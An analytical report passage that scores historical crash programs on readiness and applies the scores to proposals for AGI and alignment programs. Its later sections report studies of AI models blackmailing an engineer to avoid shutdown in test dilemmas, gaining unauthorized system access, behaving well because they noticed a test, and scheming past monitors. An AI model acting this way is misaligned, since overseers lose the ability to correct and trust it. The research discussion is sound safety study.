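4. Do experts with nothing to gain from the program agree that the main principles are known?

The table scores each program on what people knew at the date shown. A yes counts as 1, a partial yes as ½ and a no as 0.

| Program and goal | Possible? | Progress measure? | Routes? | Experts agree? | Score | Reached? |
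|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, December 1942: an atomic bomb | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 | Yes |
| Human Genome Project, 1990: the human DNA sequence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 | Yes |
| Apollo, May 1961: people on the moon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | 3½ | Yes |
| Fusion plan, 1976: a demonstration power plant | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | 3 | No |
| HIV drugs, 1984: lasting control of the virus | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | 1½ | Yes |
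| War on Cancer, 1971: a general cure | Partly | No | Partly | No | 1 | No |
| HIV vaccine, 1984: protection from infection | Partly | No | Partly | No | 1 | No |
| Human Brain Project, 2013: a simulated human brain | No | No | Partly | No | ½ | No |

Several of these scores are open to dispute. Compton and some of his colleagues later led parts of the Manhattan Project, so they had a stake in the answer. The project still gets a yes for expert agreement because British scientists had reached the same conclusion separately. Apollo gets a yes for routes because Low had identified at least two that seemed feasible, although NASA used one that wasn't on his list.

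By 1976, fusion power had been only partly shown to be possible. Stars and hydrogen bombs prove that fusion releases energy, but nobody had controlled it well enough to get more energy out than they put in. The planners were confident, but they stood to benefit from the plan and admitted that the physics had gaps.

By 1971, doctors could cure a few cancers with drugs, so it was not absurd to hope for a general cure. The death rate doesn't count here as a measure of progress because it responded too slowly to guide a search for a cure, though a more generous scorer might give it half a point.

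The Human Brain Project's score for expert agreement could easily be based on hindsight, because most of its critics signed their protest letter a year after it won its funding. But Frégnac and Laurent already disagreed with some of its promises when they joined. If the Commission had asked neuroscientists privately whether anyone knew how to simulate a brain, many would probably have said no.

The scores apply to goals, not whole fields. The more modest goal in the National Cancer Act would have scored at least 3, since doctors already had the Pap test and knew that smoking caused lung cancer. The European Commission's official goal for the brain project would also have scored well.

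### How much a forecaster should learn from this

Three of the four programs that scored 3 or more reached their goals, compared with one of the four that scored less. This is weak evidence that the tests predict success, because a split at least this favorable would happen by chance about 24 percent of the time if the scores had nothing to do with success.

It also depends on how people define the goals. HIV drugs count as a success here because they control the virus, but they don't cure the infection (Brüssow, 2026, *Recent Developments in HIV Antivirals*). By the standard applied to cancer, HIV treatment would be a failure too. Every remaining success would then have a high score, and the chance of getting such a split by luck would fall to 7 percent. The result isn't solid, because relabeling one case changes it this much.

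The choice of famous cases matters too, because it leaves out programs like the Soviet attempt to land a person on the moon in the 1960s. Soviet engineers had much the same scientific knowledge as the Americans, but design bureaus competed for the work and the money, and the giant rocket failed on all four test flights. The program would have scored about as well as Apollo, so a high score doesn't guarantee success.

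Including the Soviet program makes a high score weaker evidence that a program will succeed. In the table, three-quarters of the successes have high scores, compared with a quarter of the failures, so a high score is three times as common among successes. If we add the Soviet program, two of the five failures have high scores and the ratio drops to just under two. If a forecaster initially gives a new program a 30 percent chance of reaching its goal, then with the Soviet program included, a high score should raise that to roughly 45 percent and a low score should lower it to roughly 15 percent.

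Even those changes are probably too large. Anyone who fills in the table today knows which programs worked, and that is hard to forget when choosing between "partly" and "no". The four questions also came from some of the same cases they are supposed to explain. A fairer trial would have people who don't know the history score the programs from the original documents, with names and dates removed. It would also include many more programs, some of them obscure.

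A low score seems more useful as a warning against promising a date than as a prediction of failure. HIV treatment started with 1½ points and succeeded 12 years later. Caution is reasonable because, as *Confronting AIDS* noted, scientists are rarely certain "when or if" basic findings will apply to a disease (National Academies Press).

Scores can also change quickly. By the end of 1986, HIV treatment would have scored about 3 points, because AZT had worked in patients and scientists could list several other ways to attack the virus. The vaccine would still have scored about 1. Broder's small group did much of the work that raised the treatment score, at first with no extra money.

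A sponsor who gets a low score can fund the experiments most likely to change it before funding the whole program. The 1941 committee recommended something similar, even though it was sure a bomb would work. Before the government spent large sums, the members wanted it to build trial versions of the two separation machines and make enough uranium-235 to measure its properties. They expected this first stage to cost "some millions of dollars".

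## Does the record apply to a crash program for AGI?

The proposal for a Manhattan Project to build AGI dates from November 2024. Since then, private companies have put far more money into AI than the government has, and AI systems have produced proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades. Cancer, fusion and the Human Brain Project are a good guide to a crash program for AGI only if AGI is still an unsolved scientific problem. If it has become an engineering problem, Apollo is the better comparison.

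### What Washington has proposed

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* suggests two steps toward a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would give the executive branch money and authority for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress would also have the defense secretary give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in a system that requires suppliers to fill government orders ahead of others.

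All 12 commissioners approved the report, and they put the AGI program first among their ten most important recommendations. But they didn't specify a sum, a date or an agency to run it. Their definition of AGI contains two standards, so it also isn't clear when the program would be finished.

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, aims to apply AI to scientific problems in fields such as biotechnology, advanced manufacturing and nuclear energy. It is not an AGI program, although the executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy runs the mission and is building a shared platform of supercomputers, scientific data and AI models.

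In July 2026 the Department of Energy announced the first 278 Genesis Mission projects, chosen from more than 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of them and national laboratories 87, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to make nuclear plants faster to build and cheaper to run. Federal agencies had by then committed more than $5 billion to the mission, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*.

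The Department of Energy announced 12 larger awards in October, worth $159 million in total. One went to Commonwealth Fusion Systems for a detailed computer model of its SPARC reactor, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The words "Super Intelligence" in the title reflect a change of vocabulary, not a more ambitious goal for the mission. Nine days earlier, the president had ordered that the term "artificial intelligence" be replaced, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

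Genesis has the same weakness as the Cancer Moonshot of 2016. It aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, but scientists have no agreed unit of productivity. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). If those reports are right, any count of what Genesis achieves should subtract what the research that lost funding would have found.

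### Two programs from the 1980s

Governments have tried to speed up work on machine intelligence before. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason with knowledge and, according to popular accounts, converse and translate between languages. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who directed the research, chose logic programming, in which people write down facts and rules and the computer deduces what follows. His engineers planned machines with many processors that would make at least 100 million deductions a second, about a thousand times as many as existing machines.

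They more or less reached that speed. But speed was a poor measure of progress, for much the same reason as the numbers on Henry Markram's chart. Faster deduction brought the goal closer only if slow deduction was what kept computers from understanding people. Meanwhile, ordinary workstations had become fast and cheap, so companies had little use for the special machines. Andrew Pollack reported in *'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation* (The New York Times, 1992) that the government had spent more than $400 million and was offering the software free to anyone. Fuchi maintained that the press had exaggerated the project's aims and that parallel computers for logic had been the real goal.

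The US military's research agency, DARPA, started its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, partly in response to Japan. It spent an extra $1 billion over ten years, according to Roland and Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA wanted a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles. Its plan relied heavily on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The plan also depended on better chips, computers and AI software being ready in time for one another.

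The software didn't keep up. The Army's vehicle could follow a road slowly, but shadows and changes in the light interfered with its navigation, and DARPA abandoned the vehicle in the late 1980s. Roland and Shiman credit the program with significant technical successes, though it never achieved machine intelligence.

A peripheral project in the program was already using a more promising method. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University, partly funded by Strategic Computing, trained a small neural network to steer a van by giving it example images of roads. A neural network learns by adjusting the strength of many simple connections until its output is right, and today's leading AI systems are enormous networks of this kind.

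But even a sponsor who recognized the importance of neural networks in 1989 could not have bought anything like the present results. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown et al., 2020) took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. The Cray-2, the fastest computer of 1985, could perform at most 1.9 billion a second and would have needed about five million years. If DARPA had spent its whole billion dollars on Cray-2s, at roughly $15 million each, the machines together would have needed around 80,000 years.

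The two programs therefore fit the view that money can't replace missing science. Both sponsors backed the wrong method, and the right one needed computers that nobody could build at the time. But the programs are weaker evidence about a program today than they first appear, because companies now have those computers.

### The case that AGI is unsolved science

In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), Martin and Halina argued that physicists had done the hard scientific work before the bomb project began, whereas nobody understood the principles behind intelligence, in animals or machines. The bomb was also a sharply defined problem. After the first test explosion, everyone on the project knew it had succeeded, but researchers don't agree on how they would recognize AGI. Martin and Halina thought a crash program in a field whose principles were still unknown would be a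 much riskier investment.

The Icelandic AI researcher Kristinn Thórisson was harsher about the Commission's proposal. In *Laughable Madness*, he compared it to funding a Manhattan Project for alchemy in the 1100s. Alchemists had impressive tools but no theory of matter, so they could not know that their methods would never make gold. He wrote that "contemporary AI is theory-free", that existing theories of intelligence are patchy, and that without a proper theory a Manhattan Project for AGI "will never work". He expected such a program to produce some new technology, but only a disappointing continuation of what already existed.

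They are right that researchers lack a good theory. Engineers can describe every calculation in a large neural network but can't predict which abilities it will have. AGI seems to meet this report's definition of unsolved science.

Still, the lack of a theory matters less in some fields than in others. Richard Nelson thought research did worst where people lacked understanding and couldn't learn much from trial and error. AI researchers can learn a lot that way. They can change one part of a training method, run it on a small model and compare the results within days. An exact copy of the finished model also behaves the same way in another laboratory. Researchers have also found scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the resources used to train a model and how well it performs.

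So the alchemy comparison is only partly apt, because the alchemists lacked gold as well as a theory. If each decade of their work had turned a larger share of the lead into gold, a sponsor could reasonably have kept paying without knowing why it worked. The dispute is about whether the gains from current methods will continue all the way to AGI. A theory might settle that, but without one, people have to judge from the gains so far.

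### The evidence in late 2026

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, did about as badly as the public. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted a top score of 32 percent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but the top score reached 94 percent by September.

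Anyone who expected in 2024 that current methods would soon stop producing progress would have done badly on these questions. But eighteen months is a short time, and fusion's best triple product rose for more than 25 years before it stalled.

The proofs are harder to reconcile with Thórisson's view. In 2024 he could cite a study in which GPT-4 failed at tic-tac-toe. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the releases in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). In October an internal Anthropic model had refuted two assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain basic problems. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) simplified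 and strengthened the model's proof. The Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, was also proved in November, again with the help of AI.

These results show that current methods can do more than rearrange what people already know. They are weaker evidence about intellectual work in general, because mathematics is unusually well suited to learning by trial and error. A proof is either right or wrong, and a computer can often check it, while most office work can't be checked this way.

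Epoch AI, a research group, gave six recent models messier tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of that standard, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop after a first attempt and fail to recognize which findings mattered. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

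*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) measures how much of OpenAI's own research can be done by its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. In October they completed an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

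Doubling in seven months is fast, but 46 percent is further from working unaided than it may sound. Suppose a two-day project consists of five such tasks in a row, and success on each is independent of the others. The agents would finish the project unaided only about 2 percent of the time. With a success rate of 79 percent per task, they would finish it 31 percent of the time, and with 95 percent, 77 percent of the time. In practice, people step in to correct mistakes, and OpenAI probably hands over tasks that it expects its agents to manage. OpenAI and Epoch AI both know this kind of work well, but OpenAI also sells the product it was measuring.

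Overall, this evidence favors the people who think known methods will go much further, and it has shifted in their favor quickly. It doesn't show that those methods will be enough. The remaining faults, such as poor judgment about what matters, might disappear with more training or might need a new idea to fix, and the results so far are consistent with both.

### Scoring AGI on the four tests

The table uses the four readiness tests and scoring from the previous section. The two 1980s programs share a row because their scores are identical.

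| Program and goal | Possible? | Progress measure? | Routes? | Experts agree? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing, 1982–83: machine intelligence | Partly | No | Partly | No | 1 |
| AGI, November 2024: most intellectual work, as well as people do it | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | 1½ |
| AGI, December 2026: the same goal | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | 2½ |
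| AGI, December 2026: better than the best people at everything | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | 1½ |

General intelligence is possible, since people have it, but nobody has yet built a computer that does most intellectual work as well as they do. Fusion power was in a similar position in 1976, so AGI also gets a "partly".

The share of real tasks that AI completes unaided is close to a good measure of progress. But most people follow benchmarks, which can mislead. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, yet they were 17 points apart on Epoch's real work.

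Researchers can now list the main routes, including larger models, more practice on problems with checkable answers, and using AI to help design its successors. They can also list the remaining problems, such as reliability and learning on the job. They are less able to do this for the stricter goal, because nobody has much idea how to train a system on work that no person can judge.

Expert agreement is the most doubtful column. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, about three-quarters of the researchers who responded thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Results since then have presumably changed some minds, but the "partly" in that column is a guess.

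A score of 2½ is just below the level at which most of the earlier programs succeeded, and changing one "partly" to a "yes" would raise it to 3. The record is therefore a weak guide to whether anyone will build AGI, but it is more useful as a warning about dates. A government that promised AGI by 2030 would have a better basis than Markram had for his promise of a simulated brain, but a worse one than the fusion planners of 1976 had for theirs.

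### Partial success earns money

AI also differs from the earlier programs in who pays for the work before the goal is reached. A fusion plant can't sell anything until it passes a threshold. At a Q of 24, just below that threshold, the laser plant described earlier would have no electricity to sell. A block of simulated rat cortex has no customers either. Cancer research is in between, since a drug that helps some patients can earn a great deal, but the decades of biology behind it mostly can't.

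An AI system can be useful long before it is reliable. For example, suppose a task is worth $100 to a company, running the AI costs $10, and having someone check the result costs $20. The company discards wrong results. The AI is worth using if it succeeds more than 30 percent of the time, and at 46 percent the company gains an average of $16 per task. The threshold depends mostly on the cost of checking. If checking took as much effort as doing the work, even a system that was right 95 percent of the time would lose money.

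Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing cited in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). Even allowing for inflation, the 2026 quarter's revenue was several times what the two governments spent on the Fifth Generation project and Strategic Computing, which together cost about $1.4 billion over ten years.

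This removes one of the main ways earlier programs failed. The US fusion budget shrank after the oil crisis ended, although nothing had gone wrong in the laboratory. AI companies don't depend on politicians staying interested, and every paying customer gives them evidence about what their systems can and can't do.

Revenue can mislead, however, because it measures how useful today's systems are, not how close they are to AGI. Customers also paid for expert systems, which were useful but were not on the way to general intelligence. According to Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, and soon afterwards many of its companies failed to deliver on their promises.

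Investors can also lose patience. Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent over the previous quarter, down from 144 percent the quarter before, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million. The filing lists about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. If growth stalled well short of AGI, investors could cut funding faster and more deeply than Congress ever cut it for fusion.

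### What a government program would add

A crash program for AGI would add little money unless it were enormous. Chessen and Martell estimate that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4 percent of US economic output a year, which would be about $100 billion today. Anthropic's commitments alone would pay for nearly nine years of a program that size. In 2019, Martin and Halina could still argue that no AI project came near the Manhattan Project's budget, which they put at $30 billion in 2019 dollars, and that only a wealthy state could raise that much. Private investors have since proved the second claim wrong.

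Much of any new money would also go to higher prices. Anthropic mainly blamed its operating loss on expensive short-term computing contracts, which suggests that chips and data centers are already scarce. A government that entered the same market would be bidding against the companies it wanted to help. The Commission's DX rating would determine who got chips first, but it would not increase the supply.

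A government could pool the researchers and computing power now divided among rival AI companies, much as the Manhattan Project brought most of the relevant physicists together on one goal. This would reduce duplicated experiments and allow larger training runs. But it would also leave fewer independent judgments about what to try, and a single agency can confidently back the wrong method, as happened in Strategic Computing.

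The better opportunity is in research that companies have little reason to fund. Chessen and Martell want public money for technical approaches other than the ones now earning revenue, partly in case China succeeds with a different one. The leading companies all train large neural networks in broadly similar ways, so if those networks lack something essential, most of the private money is exposed to the same error, as in the illustration of ten routes with a shared mistake. One percent of an Apollo-sized budget would be $1 billion a year, as much as Strategic Computing spent in ten years, before inflation. This research could be the part of the program that matters if current methods fall short, and if they turn out to be enough, the government will have wasted only a small part of its budget.

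Some of their other suggestions are engineering targets, where crash programs have a much better record. They want more power plants, better protection against the theft of models, and shared data on how experts solve practical problems. They also want help for small businesses that want to use AI, modeled on the agricultural extension offices that taught farmers new methods. None of this requires a discovery, and much of it would be useful even if AGI never arrived.

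The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks the government should not try to speed up AGI. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), he called the Commission's proposal a "suicide race" because nobody knows how to control such a system, and recommended building more limited AI tools instead. Thórisson opposed the same program because he was sure it would fail, while Tegmark feared it would work. Evidence from the past two years has weakened Thórisson's objection and made Tegmark's more pressing, unless researchers can solve alignment in time.

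## Does the record apply to a crash program for alignment?

If researchers solved alignment before anyone built AGI, the main objection to racing for AGI would be much weaker. Several people have therefore proposed a crash program for alignment. Van Merwijk (2022), in *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, imagined one with dozens of the top AI scientists and a budget of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. It would start in a hurry, once people realized that AGI was only months or years away.

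He didn't expect it to work if the scientists knew no more than they did in 2022. They had no shared understanding of the problem and no broad roadmap for solving it, so he thought even very large sums would not be enough. He wanted researchers to clarify the problem and narrow down the approaches first.

A commenter replying to van Merwijk compared alignment with the atomic bomb. In 1942 physicists mainly needed two numbers: how much uranium-235 a bomb would take and how fast a plant could separate it. Dividing the first by the second gave the time to the first bomb. Nobody can do a similar calculation for alignment.

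Samuel Hammond's 2023 proposal for the Foundation for American Innovation depended less on a roadmap. He wanted the US government to make the leading AI companies disclose their plans in confidence and work together on safety. Low-risk work would go on as before, but the riskiest training would happen only in government data centers disconnected from outside networks. The government would also build models more powerful than companies could profitably build, so that researchers could study the dangers years early.

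Hammond thought several billion dollars would be enough. GPT-4 had cost at most $200 million to train, so that budget could have put the government well ahead of the companies. The same budget couldn't do that now, because Anthropic's spending commitments alone are more than a hundred times as large.

His secure data centers still make sense, and building them is an engineering goal. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The models could reach the internet because of a mistake in another company's test setup. A physically disconnected data center would have prevented that access.

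Others have suggested on internet forums that donors fund a network of universities devoted to alignment, or pay a permanent income to anyone who works on it. Critics asked how donors would tell real researchers from people who only wanted the money. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about the dangers of AI, wrote in February 2023 that "There are not simple ways to throw money at the problem."

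One common explanation is that alignment is "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers don't agree on what the problem is or what a solution would look like. Without that agreement, a manager who divides the work among a hundred people can't expect the pieces to fit together as they would in a settled field, because those people may do good work on different problems.

### A four-year program that lasted ten months

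The closest thing to a crash program for alignment so far began in July 2023, when OpenAI set up its Superalignment team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. OpenAI set a four-year goal of solving the core technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had already secured. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use a great deal of computing power to run it on the problem.

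Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that he had disagreed for some time with the company's leaders about its priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that OpenAI had never provided the promised 20 percent.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be just over 1 percent of the total four years later.

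Like the fusion plan of 1976, Superalignment never got the resources it was supposed to have, so we can learn very little from its end about whether four years would have been enough. The clearer lesson is that an alignment team inside an AI company competes for chips with the company's next product, and will probably lose whenever the company feels pressed by its rivals.

The British government has instead tried many small grants. Its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in 2025 and awarded more than £27 million in the first round, with grants of up to £1 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the money went to 60 projects in eight countries and that OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. The average grant was about £450,000. The whole round, roughly $36 million, equals about five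 hours of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

### The case for optimism

Researchers have better results than they had in 2023. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned", but he is very worried about future ones. He uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, which runs from trivial through the steam engine, Apollo and the P versus NP problem to impossible.

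Engineers built and improved steam engines for about a century before anyone worked out the theory of heat that explained them. If alignment is similar, researchers can keep finding and fixing faults, and the lack of a theory may not matter much.

Some recent work fits this description. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training methods to stop this, mostly using Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. The table shows how often Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over three kinds of dilemma. A token is a word or part of a word.

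| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Examples of good behavior in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas themselves | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on the advice conversations worked as well as training on about 28 times as much text that closely resembled the test. In those conversations, the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it. The model evidently learned something more general than how to pass the test, and it also did best on a broader, automated check of its behavior.

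In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about AI systems behaving well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 percent to 19 percent, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Similar gains lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for good answers.

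The researchers couldn't fully explain why some of their methods worked, but they could train several versions of a model, compare them and keep the best. Richard Nelson thought this kind of trial and error could make up for weak understanding. Anthropic has used the researchers' methods on every main Claude model since Opus 4.5.

### Whether alignment has a progress measure

The same experiments showed that test scores can mislead. Training on dilemmas like those in the test reduced misbehavior on the test, but not on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly in this way, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky, largely because it can improve test scores without fixing the underlying problem.

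A model may also behave well because it has noticed that someone is testing it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of Sonnet 4.5, which scored perfectly on a misalignment test but often wrote that the situation looked like a test. When Anthropic's researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it less aware of being tested, some of the misbehavior came back.

Hiding some of the tests makes the scores more trustworthy. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* for ten well-known failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around a model's safeguards. For each failure, they chose three to five public tests to improve scores on and kept another hidden.

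They combined the public scores using a geometric mean, which drops sharply if a method does badly on any one test. Suppose a method closes 80 percent of the gap to a perfect score on two tests and 10 percent on a third. The ordinary average is 57 percent, but the geometric mean is 40 percent, and it would be zero if the third score had not improved at all. The best methods also improved the hidden scores for all ten failures. When the researchers used only one public test, the improvement didn't carry over to the hidden scores.

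There are decent progress measures for particular failures, but alignment also includes behavior in situations that nobody has tested, where the measures are much weaker. Even if a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a model that faced similar situations a million times a day would misbehave about 3,000 times a day. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both.

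*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey and Kutasov both work at Anthropic, and Lindsey wrote seven months after Kutasov, so the earlier successes evidently haven't settled the matter there.

Some of the measures may get worse as models improve. Researchers often catch misbehavior by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. Fusion physicists didn't have this problem, because a plasma's temperature didn't become harder to measure as it rose.

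### Letting AI do the research

The cancer and fusion programs had to wait years for universities to train new scientists. An alignment program might be able to buy much of its labor as computing power. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them". Their AI agents outperformed people at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's guidance, a problem OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on in 2023.

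In the hidden-test study, AI agents also invented the training methods. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, spent about half an hour training a small model with it, looked at the public scores and tried again. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced alignment researchers for ideas on seven of the failures and gave them up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20 percent for the researchers, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

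The contest favored the agents, because the people had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents were cheap, at about $4 an hour each. Running five of them for 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the chips for training, whereas one person's eight hours cost $1,200. For problems with good tests, the agents are substantial progress toward what Superalignment set out to build, less than four years after OpenAI announced it.

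Most of the hard problems in alignment don't have such tests. The paper version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), acknowledges that its results may not extend to open-ended work that people find hard to supervise. It also doesn't test whether the improvements would survive a lot of further training on other tasks.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, argue that this kind of work could go badly wrong even if the AI agents aren't trying to sabotage it. All four of them work at the UK's AI Security Institute. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

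1. Before releasing a new model, somebody has to estimate how likely it is to be scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal of its own.
2. Nobody can safely measure this by giving the model a chance to do serious harm and watching what happens. Researchers have to use indirect evidence and judge how much it means.
3. People are often wrong in such judgments. AI agents that learn from people's approval will tend to make the mistakes that people don't notice.
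4. In most sciences, later experiments expose the mistakes. In alignment, the first clear sign of a mistake could be a dangerous model that is already in use.

The last step explains why alignment may differ from the steam engine. Boilers exploded and killed people, but the survivors could find out why and build better ones. How much this difference matters depends on whether early AI failures will be small enough to learn from. So far they have been, and optimists can fairly point out that researchers learned a lot from the blackmail tests without anyone getting hurt.

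Bowkis and colleagues also worry that many studies by similar AI agents will share the same errors. Suppose people start with even odds that a new model is scheming, and ten studies test for it. Each study always clears a safe model, but has a 50 percent chance of missing a scheming one. If the studies are independent and all ten clear the model, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. Now suppose there is also a 20 percent chance that all ten share a false assumption that would make them miss scheming. The chance that the model is scheming then falls only to about 17 percent, and ten more studies of the same kind would barely lower it.

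Some evidence suggests that agents do think alike. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that when researchers ran the same project several times, the agents kept arriving at the same strategies and making the same mistakes. The agents also often misunderstood the purpose of the task when they had a score to improve.

Checking could therefore replace labor as the main bottleneck. The agents in the hidden-test study tried about 150 methods for each of ten failures, or about 1,500 in total. Checking them properly would be about six years of work for one person at a rate of one a day. The researchers required the agents to write a short paper explaining each method before seeing its results, which should help, and other AI systems checked the code. But AI checkers may share the agents' errors.

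### A date that other people set

Nixon, Markram and the fusion planners had some choice about their target dates, and a late success would still have been valuable. An alignment program has to finish before somebody builds AI systems that would be dangerous without it, and its sponsor may have no control over when that happens.

An alignment program might have little time. Lermen (2026) cites a prediction by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that a fully automated research system will exist by 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that AI research will happen with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Both men work for companies that benefit when people expect fast progress. But automated research could speed up AI development a great deal, so an alignment program might have less time than the same forecasts suggest for AGI.

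In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith thinks people have "a real shot" at automating the research safely, though he sees many ways to fail. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he said that alignment might take a lot of work in a short time and that human researchers are slow and few. If he is right, a sponsor may have to use AI agents for the research even if nobody has fully worked out how to check their work.

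A deadline makes some of the usual complaints about crash programs less important. It becomes sensible to pay extra for speed and to fund several approaches at once. Wasting a good deal of money on alignment would be reasonable if the rest produced results in time.

But a deadline can also push researchers away from the basic science they lack. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, used to focus on a long-term effort to understand them fully. Lindsey writes that over the past year it has moved toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team has good reasons, including the need to investigate real incidents, and it still does some basic research. But if alignment depends on a theory that takes ten years to develop, a field in which every team made the same choice would never develop it.

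### Scoring alignment on the four tests

The answer to each readiness question depends on how ambitious the goal is, so the table scores three versions of alignment as of December 2026.

| Goal | Possible? | Progress measure? | Routes? | Experts agree? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer known failures in current models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | 3½ |
| AGI that is reliable, including in untested situations | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | 1½ |
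| The same for systems far more capable than people | No | No | Partly | No | ½ |

A crash program to reduce known failures would score as well as Apollo did in 1961. A government could set a target, pay for the work and expect to see progress.

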